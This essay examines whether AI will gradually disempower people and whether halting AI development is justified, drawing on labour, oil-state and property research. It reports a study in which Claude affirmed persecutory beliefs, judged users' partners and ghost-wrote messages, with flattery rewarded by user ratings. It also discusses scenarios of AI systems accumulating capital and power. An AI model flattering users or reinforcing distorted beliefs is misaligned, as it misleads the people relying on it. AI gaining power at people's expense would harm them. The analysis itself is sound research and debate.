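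Suppose a factory would gain $50,000 a year by running at night, and each of 1,000 nearby households would pay up to $100 a year for quiet. Quiet is worth $100,000 to the households in total, so they could pay the factory $60,000 to close at night and everyone would be better off. In practice, households almost never make such deals, because collecting $60 from each one is too much trouble and each hopes the others will pay. AI agents could negotiate the deal with very little effort, and could commit each household to pay only if enough of its neighbours did.

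Kulveit and colleagues propose something similar, AI delegates, so they agree with the optimists that AI could strengthen people's influence. The two sides disagree about whether it will do so if companies and states simply follow their present incentives.

### What people can do with AI

There is good evidence that AI makes people more capable at particular tasks. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks typical of their jobs, and a random half could use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. The weaker writers gained most. This fits the idea that AI helps those who start with less, although everyone in the experiment was college-educated.

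More recent evidence from workplaces supports the same conclusion but is less rigorous. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Staff wrote more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts. However, the study did not assign the tools at random, so the gains may have other causes, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the result because it sells the tools.

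Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it and come to rely on the agents that do the work for them. She worries that when an agent then makes a mistake it cannot fix, no person will be able to fix it either.

An experiment in Turkish high schools supports part of this. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand students, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students without AI. But in a later exam, which everyone sat without AI, they scored 17 per cent worse than students who had practised without it. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers. They did even better in practice,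 and their exam results showed no significant harm. The harm therefore depended on how students used AI. These students were still learning, so the study doesn't show that experienced workers lose skills they already have.

Most regular AI users believe they are learning. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users for the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Of these, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, and 57 per cent said it had made their skills more valuable. Those who handed over whole tasks reported learning as often as everyone else. But these are regular users judging themselves, and Anthropic acknowledges that their skills could still be eroding.

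Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Sharma and colleagues think a lost skill matters when people need it to see the world accurately, or to judge and act according to their own values. Mitchell's worry is hardest to dismiss for the skill of checking AI, because people who lose that skill can no longer tell whether the replacement works.

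### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

The GPS example comes from the first large study of whether AI assistants disempower their users. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude without reading individual users' messages. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

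The study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 or 100 exchanges, and appeared to send what it wrote. A few later regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me".

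Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which a conversation could badly distort somebody's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day could still produce tens of thousands of severe cases, which is a real problem for the people affected. But the figure is weak evidence that AI takes more power from users in general than it gives them.

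Sharma and colleagues also found that, in conversations users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. They could not tell why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train models to win approval may therefore be encouraging more such conversations, although some people may like to defer.

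Sharma and colleagues say little about relative or collective power. By their definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered. A whole population could keep clear beliefs and authentic values while losing any say over its government. They do suggest, as a link to gradual disempowerment, that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even when the teams' output reflects nobody's values very well. They did not test this hypothesis about what such conversations could lead to.

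### Does AI help people or replace them?

The Economic Index counts a conversation as automation when the user asks Claude to complete a task with little further input, and as augmentation when the user works on the task with Claude, checks their own work or tries to learn something. PPC Land reported that augmentation accounted for 53 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer site in February 2026, up from 52 per cent in November.

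Data from the consumer site leave out much of the work that companies automate, because companies often reach Claude through its API, which lets their own software send it tasks. The January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that automated use dominated on the API. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) described coding tasks moving from the consumer site to more automated use through the API. Automated sales outreach and automated trading had also at least doubled their shares of API use in three months.

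Even a perfect count of conversations would not show whether AI displaces people. If a shop owner spends an hour improving an advert with Claude, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if the shop owner has stopped paying a copywriter. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as an open research question how to distinguish AI that usefully augments people from AI that displaces their influence. Employment records are better evidence than chats, at least for displacement from work.

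Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, then measured how employment had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

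This evidence offers some support to both optimists and pessimists. Young workers did worst in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to complement their work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them lost or left their jobs.

AI may not be the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and discouraged hiring, and occupations exposed to AI often can be done from home or require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked these explanations with a related measure, the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The ranges below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

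| Other influences allowed for | Gap for workers aged 22–25, in percentage points | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but controlling for education cuts it roughly in half, and what remains could be due to chance. This is the most serious difficulty for the view that AI caused the gap, because employers may simply want fewer new graduates. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education might also remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours this second reading. They also report that exposed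 and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Employers say AI has affected their hiring. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to a Japanese-language summary by HeadTopics, employees had lost jobs to automation at two of the companies, while about two-thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI and ten had increased it. At one law firm, junior lawyers were getting less practice because AI wrote some first drafts, so the firm had them correct those drafts with senior colleagues.

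The decline in junior hiring resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. When firms expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it. Fewer people then learn to do it, and AI becomes harder to do without. If this is happening, the experienced workers who now benefit from AI will have few successors, and augmentation will give way to displacement.

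Anthropic may be an early example of that process. By the company's own measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. "Led" means that Claude did the work from start to finish under supervision. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27 to 9 per cent.

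Narayanan and Kapoor could also point to Anthropic, where by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Business Today reports that the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for people, and that the share of sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent. This supports their prediction that people's work will shift towards directing and checking AI, but it doesn't show that a large part of the population will do this work, or for how long. Companies have a strong incentive to remove the bottleneck, and the new work seems to suit experienced staff better than beginners.

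### Power over other people

When everyone gets the same tool, their positions relative to one another may not change. If every applicant for a job uses AI to improve their cover letter, the letters get better, but the employer still hires only one person.

Optimists have a good answer to this in cases like the tenant's. The landlord could already afford a lawyer, so AI helps the tenant much more than the landlord. Cheap advice narrows the gap between two sides when the stronger one already had most of the help it could use.

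The answer is weaker where better AI keeps adding to an advantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings on their behalf in four parallel markets. Two used only Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, and two mixed it with Haiku, a weaker and cheaper one. According to Particle News, agents for 69 employees closed 186 trades worth just over $4,000. Stronger models got better deals, and people with weaker agents did not realise they were doing worse.

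The stakes were small and the traders were colleagues, so the experiment cannot show how agents would behave in a wage dispute or a divorce. But it reveals a problem for Krier's proposal. If people can't tell that their agent is losing, they have no reason to complain or find a better one, and the people with the most money will usually have the best agents.

Access to AI is also very unequal. In September 2025, Anthropic compared countries' use of Claude with the level expected from their working-age populations. Use was 4.6 times the expected level in Singapore and 0.2 times in Nigeria, a 23-fold difference per person. By February 2026, the top 20 countries accounted for 48 per cent of use adjusted for population, up from 45 per cent in Anthropic's previous report. Claude is only one product, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or cheaper ones, so the gap for AI as a whole could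 be smaller. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the people with the least power are gaining the most.

### Power over institutions

AI could strengthen people's collective power. A residents' group could use it to summarise a 2,000-page planning document overnight and find the clause that affects them. Voters could ask an AI delegate to follow every bill in parliament and warn them when one threatens their interests. A trustworthy delegate could also explain laws that have become too complex for citizens to follow unaided.

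Other kinds of advocacy would lose value as they became easier. A politician who receives 10,000 handwritten letters learns that 10,000 people cared enough to write. If AI agents can write the letters in a minute, the politician learns much less from them and may have another AI system read them.

Bargaining works only for people who have something to offer. Suppose the households near the factory lose most of their income, and each can now pay only $20 a year for quiet. Their agents can raise $20,000, but the factory gains $50,000 by running at night, so it runs. The households have lost their influence because they have become poor, even though their agents bargained perfectly and at no cost. Workers whom an employer can do without are in the same position, however good their agents are. Krier's agents can only use the leverage people still have. Whether people could get leverage from property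 or votes instead is a separate question.

AI delegates might also come to replace the people they represent. A person who reads a delegate's advice and sometimes overrules it is using a tool, but someone whose delegate handles thousands of negotiations a day can check only a handful. That person has handed over most of those decisions, even if each result is what they would have wanted. The proposal then depends on the delegate's faithfulness, and the thumbs-up ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' approval is a poor test of faithfulness.

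### What would a halt withhold?

A halt would leave existing models in use, so the tenant would keep the chatbot and the migrant the translator. Companies could keep making these models cheaper, and people in Nigeria probably have more to gain from cheap access to a current model than from a better one they can't afford. People may also get better at using the models they have. In its March edition, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after allowing for differences in task, model and country. Practice may explain some of that gap, though some may exist because people who got nothing from Claude stopped using it.

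The objection to the halt is still partly right. Current models make mistakes, and the people who suffer most from them are those who cannot pay an expert to check the answer. Under a halt, a tenant in a dispute with a landlord would wait longer for a more reliable model, while the landlord could keep paying a lawyer. But a halt would also help the tenant, because the best existing agents would become cheap and the landlord could not buy more capable ones, though the landlord could still run more copies.

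A halt would do less to stop displacement than its supporters might hope. Companies reduced junior hiring while using models that a halt would leave in place, and they are still adapting to those models. New products built on existing models can also change how much people delegate. In its June edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings were higher in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, than in ordinary chats. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude still decided more in Claude Code when both products used the same class of model, and Anthropic concluded that the product probably mattered more than the model. A firm could therefore go from working with AI to handing it whole tasks without a new model.

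The rise in research led by Claude is better evidence for a halt. If more capable models caused most of the rise, a halt now might keep AI dependent on human direction for much work. If better tools and new habits caused it, other companies could follow with the models they already have, and a halt would only limit how far they went. Both changed at Anthropic during those six months, so we can't tell from its figures how much each contributed.

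## Could people keep control through property, taxes and votes if their work were no longer needed?

Many retired people have done no paid work for twenty years. They still own houses and shares, collect pensions and vote in large numbers, and politicians are careful not to upset them. If everyone could live like this, AI could take over every job without anybody losing influence. Premise 2 of the argument for a halt, that people's influence depends on their being needed, would then be false. This is an objection to the gradual disempowerment thesis, so it counts only indirectly against a halt.

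Pensioners are an imperfect test of whether property, taxes, law and votes would protect people if nobody's work were needed. They live among workers who pay taxes, staff hospitals and expect to grow old themselves.

### Owning the AI economy

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argues that property could still protect people. He accepts that people's wages may disappear, but says the income would still go to somebody. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, since more computers can be built quickly. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would turn AI systems into owners, because a person who lets an AI invest for them without supervision will do as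 well as an AI that keeps the profits for itself.

Only a small fraction of people own much capital, however, and Davidson expects economic power to become very concentrated. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what its makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He is therefore arguing against the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. Even if he is right, people who own no shares could lose their influence to a few hundred billionaires as completely as they could to machines.

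Owning property also doesn't necessarily bring political power. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that only "discretionary property", which the owner is free to invest as capital, can bring it. A family with a house and a small pension has some security, but hardly anything it could use to influence a government.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that even large owners of capital would keep control. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he compares humanity to the landed aristocracies that ruled most societies before the Industrial Revolution. These aristocracies owned nearly all the capital and ran the government just when factories, canals and railways needed huge investments. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, even in many countries that had no revolution.

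Millidge thinks this happened partly because the main form of capital changed from farmland to factories, which often began with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits. A landowner could in theory have bought a share of everything, but much of the growth was in firms that did not exist yet or did not need outside money. Investors have the same trouble now. Index funds hold the big listed companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic became enormously valuable while they were private and most Americans had no legal way to buy their shares. Landowners also knew less than industrialists about what a factory would earn on a given site, so they could not set rents high enough to capture all the gains. Company owners today usually know much less about their company than its managers do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems.

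Millidge also argues that small losses add up. Suppose people begin with all the capital and lose 1 per cent of their share to independent AI systems in each round of growth. Their share shrinks towards zero, but it takes 69 rounds to halve. If they lose 50 per cent in each round, which he thinks is closer to what incumbents lose in practice, they have about 3 per cent left after five rounds. The size of the loss matters a great deal, and nobody knows what it would be.

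Some readers of Millidge's post disputed its history, pointing out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who survived, and that most of those who lived off their land in the eighteenth century have no descendants who do so now. Both could be right, because a duke's descendants can be comfortable without governing anyone. Millidge predicts relative disempowerment. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago, and he expects most people to live much better during the transition to an AI economy.

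Another reader identified a more serious weakness in the analogy, which is that industrialists worked to enrich themselves. Aristocrats would probably have kept their position if their share of the capital had been matched by an equal share of industrialists and workers devoted to their interests. AI systems that faithfully served their owners would be like those devoted industrialists and workers. Millidge's arithmetic holds only if AI systems keep what they earn. His remedy is to prevent populations of AI that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own way, which he says need not involve stopping or pausing all AI.

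### Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds

If AI systems did accumulate wealth, governments could take some of it back. Davidson thinks they could easily tax AI's earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Even a small tax on wealth would change the result of Millidge's arithmetic. Suppose people lose 1 per cent of their holdings to AI systems in each round, but the government also takes 4 per cent of what the AI systems own and gives it to people. The human share then settles at 80 per cent instead of falling to zero.

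Redistribution works only if the government keeps collecting the tax and paying it out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it therefore only moves the burden from the economy to a state that no longer depends on its citizens and gains leverage over them. Losing a payment would also hurt more than it does now. Someone who loses their savings today can look for a job, but a person whose work nobody wants would have nothing to fall back on.

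Davidson suggests taxing AI to give everyone a sum of money, which the law would require them to invest, spending only the returns. This would avoid making people depend on the government every year. A government could still confiscate the investments, but that would be more conspicuous than letting an annual payment fall behind prices.

This plan would be hard to afford today. At a return of 4 per cent, an income of $20,000 a year requires an investment of $500,000. For 340 million Americans that comes to $170 trillion, more than five times what the country now produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same sum would be little more than half a year's output. But the endowment would become cheap only after AI had taken over much of the work, and by then, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the government would have less reason to provide it.

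Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with nearly everything in the paper, but in his review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks in the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people had the same votes as everybody else. Mowshowitz doesn't find this comforting, because he thinks ordinary people already have little influence. In his view, what influence they have comes from their ability to strike or rebel if a government ignores them, and from the system's need to keep them alive to do the work.

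### The evidence from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their claim about taxes with rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. They argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. Political scientists have debated for 25 years whether oil has these effects.

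Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that exported more oil were more authoritarian, even after he allowed for other differences, and this also held outside the Middle East. Exporting other minerals had a similar effect, but exporting farm goods did not. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments kept taxes low and spent freely to reduce the demand for democracy, they built stronger security forces, and their economies did not bring about the social changes that tend to precede democracy, such as more education and more specialised jobs.

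Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. In many of the tests, countries became slightly more democratic.

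Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They argued that foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s, so they expected no strong effect before then. They found that oil did make transitions to democracy less likely in the later period. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) supports their finding with evidence from the size and timing of oil discoveries. He estimates that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after thirty years than its previous trend would suggest.

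These studies suggest that oil money helps authoritarian governments stay in power when they control it. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships, which the disempowerment thesis would need for countries like the United States. Kevin Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009) found that revenue from sources other than taxes was associated with greater stability in both democracies and dictatorships. Norway was a democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969 and still is. Venezuela is a worrying exception, since it had held competitive elections for four decades before its democracy broke down under governments with plenty of oil money.

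An AI economy would resemble an oil state in that most of its income would come from something other than citizens' work, so a government that could tax that income would have less need to keep its citizens productive. But governments usually own the oil under their territory, whereas private companies own most AI. A government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies might become very attentive to them, a different danger from the independence of an oil monarchy. Rich democracies would also enter the AI economy with educated populations and long-established courts and parliaments, which few oil states had.

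In another respect, the comparison with oil states is too reassuring. Even the richest oil state needs people to carry out its orders, because oil money can pay for soldiers but can't replace them. The sheikhs also buy their medicines and aircraft from countries where people's work still matters. Norway's government still collects a great deal of tax from people who work, so its citizens have not lost the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues worry people will lose. Every government so far has needed its citizens' taxes, their obedience, or both.

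The small Gulf monarchies are probably the closest existing case. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work in the private economy. Citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. They are still far better protected than the foreign workers, whom the state can deport even though the economy depends on them. This counts somewhat against premise 2, because it shows that legal status can matter more than usefulness. It supports the objection only weakly, though, since the citizens' comfort depends on rulers they cannot vote out.

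### Would the law protect people?

Some critics of the disempowerment thesis argue that the law could protect people from much more capable AI systems, just as it already protects each person from the much greater combined strength of everyone else. Your neighbours could easily join forces and take your house, and the main thing stopping them is a system of laws and courts that nearly everyone has a reason to support. On this view, people would not need to be useful or strong to be protected, so long as the legal system kept working.

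AI-run businesses might want to keep the legal system working, because they would need courts to enforce contracts with one another. If they confiscated people's property, they might also weaken the rules that protected their own. This is a fairly good reason to expect some kind of property rights to survive.

If AI-run companies needed property law to deal with one another, that would be a stronger reason to expect the law to survive than to expect people to keep their property. Societies have often enforced property rights among their members while denying them to others. In the nineteenth century, American courts upheld contracts between settlers while the government took land from Native American nations despite its own treaties, and the settlers' property rights survived. People support laws that protect their neighbours' property partly because they could be the next victims. An AI-run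 company might not see itself as a possible victim of a rule that allowed property to be taken only from humans.

Votes depend on the state much as property does. Claassen, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, notes that the very rich in today's democracies no longer defend their property themselves but rely on the state's bureaucracy to do so. Voters likewise rely on officials to count the votes and carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments have revoked rights and seized property many times, but always with the help of people who could have refused. If AI systems took over these people's jobs, a vote would protect people only if the systems obeyed the law even when a president told them not to.

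### Could people ask their AIs for a warning?

Some AI safety researchers think gradual disempowerment would be manageable if each AI system were faithful to the person it served. According to a commenter on Mowshowitz's review, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger consider it a problem but not really an existential threat by itself. Greenblatt reasons that faithful AI systems would start working on the problem for their users.

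Suppose a company's board proposes to let an AI run the business according to a mission statement that nobody can change later. A shareholder could ask a faithful AI adviser whether shareholders would keep any control, and vote against the plan if they wouldn't. Each shareholder would be protecting their own power, so no treaty or public-spirited campaign would be needed. Senators who want to stay important would have the same motive. Davidson finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would all lose power if they had truthful AI systems to warn them.

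This is a good reply to stories in which everyone drifts into disempowerment without noticing, but it is most convincing for people who already have power. A shareholder can act on the warning, but a tenant with no shares might get the same warning and have nobody to vote against. The commenter who reported Greenblatt's and Roger's view supported it by arguing that humanity's potential would "technically" be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the earth and killed almost everyone who disagreed with him. Another reader found this disgusting. If that outcome doesn't count as existential, most people might not be safe even if disempowerment isn't existential.

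The advice also has to be honest. In the best case he can make against his own view, Davidson imagines that AI companies might stop offering systems that tell the truth about subjects that make the companies look bad, and that customers might prefer flattery anyway. The thumbs-up ratings in the study by Sharma and colleagues make it plausible that customers would prefer flattery. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that the market would suppress the truth so thoroughly that nobody heard a warning.

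A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in the same discussion that even perfectly faithful AI representatives might be unable to solve collective problems. He gave the example of several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or invent cleverer ways to commit themselves to threats. He wasn't certain, and thought the disagreement depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter at once.

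He also compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans sincerely represent the monkeys, but they spend part of their time on this work, so they earn less than humans who work only for themselves. Over time, these representatives become a small and weak constituency. Companies keep bidding for the forest, and eventually even monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

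Whether this happens depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to serve someone else. Suppose two companies are rivals. One tells its AI to do whatever it takes to win, and the other tells its AI to win and keep people in charge. If that means a person must approve every decision, the second company will be much slower and may fail. But the owners could let the AI make all the business decisions and keep only the rights to receive the profits and replace the AI. That might put the company at almost no disadvantage, in which case competition would do little to remove the owners. The monkeys' representatives fall behind because they have to understand and look after the monkeys, which is more work than sending them a dividend.

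Over a long time, though, a right to the profits can stop giving its holder any control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. Critics of this comparison point out that English kings did not lose power through inattention. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed. A warning from a truthful adviser would not have saved him. The history suggests that formal rights usually last until somebody with more force wants to take them away.

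### Do the safeguards have to come first?

People can keep shares, payments, legal rights and votes after their work is no longer needed, as pensioners and Gulf citizens show, but only if the state continues to enforce them. It would be safer to put these protections in place while people can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Evidence from oil states supports this, since countries have mostly kept the kind of government they had when the oil money arrived. Davidson would wait, because he expects people to understand the problem better as it develops, but whether institutions would react in time is a separate question.

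Even if the safeguards have to come before displacement, development doesn't necessarily have to stop until they are ready. A government could start now by taking a small part of AI companies' taxes in shares and distributing those shares to citizens. The shares would grow in value along with the companies, so ownership could spread as AI did. A halt would slow this down, because much of the wealth that would pay for an endowment would come from AI that doesn't exist yet.

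The case for a halt is stronger when the safeguard is to keep people in particular jobs. A rule that police officers, soldiers and judges must be human would preserve people who can refuse an order, but every government would be tempted to break it once machines did the work better. Mowshowitz argues that if countries cannot agree to stop developing more capable AI, they have even less hope of agreeing not to use it. A halt would prevent some of this temptation, but not where today's models can already do the work. A country that wanted soldiers who could refuse orders would also still have to pass a law requiring them to be human.

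## Does the argument simply favour the way things are now?

A law requiring judges and soldiers to be human would protect the influence people have today. Some critics ask why that influence deserves protection. They dispute premise 3, the claim that losing it would be a catastrophe, and suspect that people who accept this claim have a status-quo bias, meaning they prefer today's arrangements merely because they exist. This objection is to the gradual disempowerment thesis, and it counts against a halt only because the case for a halt relies on premise 3. It mainly concerns relative disempowerment, since hardly anybody defends absolute disempowerment.

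Critics object that the argument makes present institutions look better than they are, that every generation loses control to successors with other values, and that the line between human and artificial minds is morally arbitrary. A reader could accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

### Do institutions serve people now?

The forum post *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* agrees with much of the reasoning about disempowerment but questions its starting point. It asks how anyone would measure whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. Mowshowitz's view that ordinary people already have little influence raises a similar doubt.

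Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared 1,779 proposed changes to American policy with surveys of what people on different incomes wanted. After accounting for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the wishes of average citizens made almost no difference to which proposals became policy. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time.

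Average Americans often get the policies they want, but perhaps mainly because richer people want them too. If AI systems took the place of the rich, ordinary people would get what they wanted only while the systems' aims happened to match theirs.

Kulveit and colleagues call present institutions only "fairly aligned" with what people want, and explicitly leave aside whether they are ethical or just. They point out that markets still sustain human trafficking and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. But they argue that even the worst systems depended on people, and that those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A farm labourer without a vote had very little power, but the landowner still had to keep him fit to work, and people with so little protection have all the more reason to fear losing it.

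The charge of favouring the status quo therefore doesn't apply to the paper, but it is a reason to think a halt would not be enough. A halt would leave the labourer's modern equivalents in the same position. If people have been losing influence for reasons other than AI, they would keep losing it during a halt.

### Does every generation lose control?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued in several essays that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. Values have changed enormously over the centuries and would keep changing without AI. Our distant descendants would probably seem strange to us even if they were all human, and Hanson thinks we should regard AI systems as descendants too.

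In 1958, Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94 per cent did. The 1958 majority lost control of this question to successors with different values, and hardly anyone now calls that a catastrophe. Hanson challenges supporters of a halt to explain why losing control to AI would be different.

One difference between human descendants and AIs is that our descendants will have bodies like ours. Whatever their opinions, they will need food and air, and most will want to live, so institutions that serve them will also serve many of our needs. Even Davidson, who rejects most of the thesis, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture could more easily come to harm people once it no longer had to keep them productive.

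The timing of change also matters. Values often change because older people die and younger ones replace them, so most people keep some influence for most of their lives. With AI, people could lose that influence while they still have decades to live.

The way values change also matters. Americans came to accept interracial marriage because they, or their children, thought differently about it. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one commenter recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though he attacked its privileges, because few of its defenders were as witty. The commenter thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right, and hoped that AI writers would persuade people to give up power only if that was right too. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require anybody to change their mind. For example, the chief executive of Hammer Co. still cares about the workers when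 the robots arrive.

Hanson's charge does defeat one argument for a halt, namely that future values must not differ from ours. Anyone who believes this should also want to stop their grandchildren from holding different values, which halting AI would not do.

### Whose interests count?

Matthew Barnett, who has warned about wages falling below subsistence but still welcomes full automation, has argued that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Like Millidge, he compares humanity to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, but he stresses that most people don't regret the aristocracy's decline, because everyone else gained. If AI systems have interests of their own, Barnett thinks we should let them grow up and pursue their own goals peacefully, as we let children do. He finds the boundary between biological and silicon minds arbitrary. He finds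 a boundary between minds that can feel and minds that can't more plausible, but AI systems may turn out to be able to feel too.

The comparison works only if somebody gains. Commoners could enjoy the wealth and freedom that the aristocracy lost, but nobody knows whether AI systems can enjoy anything. If they feel nothing, the part of the economy that serves them benefits no one. Even if they can feel, competition would select them for productivity, which doesn't guarantee that they would be happy. An impartial observer would want to know much more before welcoming the change.

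The commoners also existed already, and had claims that the aristocracy was denying. Most of the AI systems that might replace us do not exist yet. On many ethical views, declining to create them wrongs nobody, whereas about eight billion living people have a claim not to lose their say over their own future. Some utilitarians disagree, because they count possible good lives as well as existing ones. For them, a large and happy population of AI systems could outweigh what people lost.

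Having interests that matter does not entitle anyone to power, either. A tourist has the same right as a citizen not to be assaulted, but cannot vote. We could protect AI systems from suffering without letting them govern. Giving them votes would also raise a problem that never arose with commoners, because software can be copied. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win the election.

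Persuasion's *Yes, Human Beings Are Exceptional*, an essay about animals, defends the boundary directly against critics who liken favouring humans to racism. It argues that racism is wrong because it asserts a difference in moral worth that isn't there, so we have to ask whether the qualities that make us human really matter. This is a fair reply to the claim that every boundary is a prejudice. It works less well for AI than for animals, since people usually cite reasoning, language and planning as the qualities that set us apart, and AI systems increasingly do all three.

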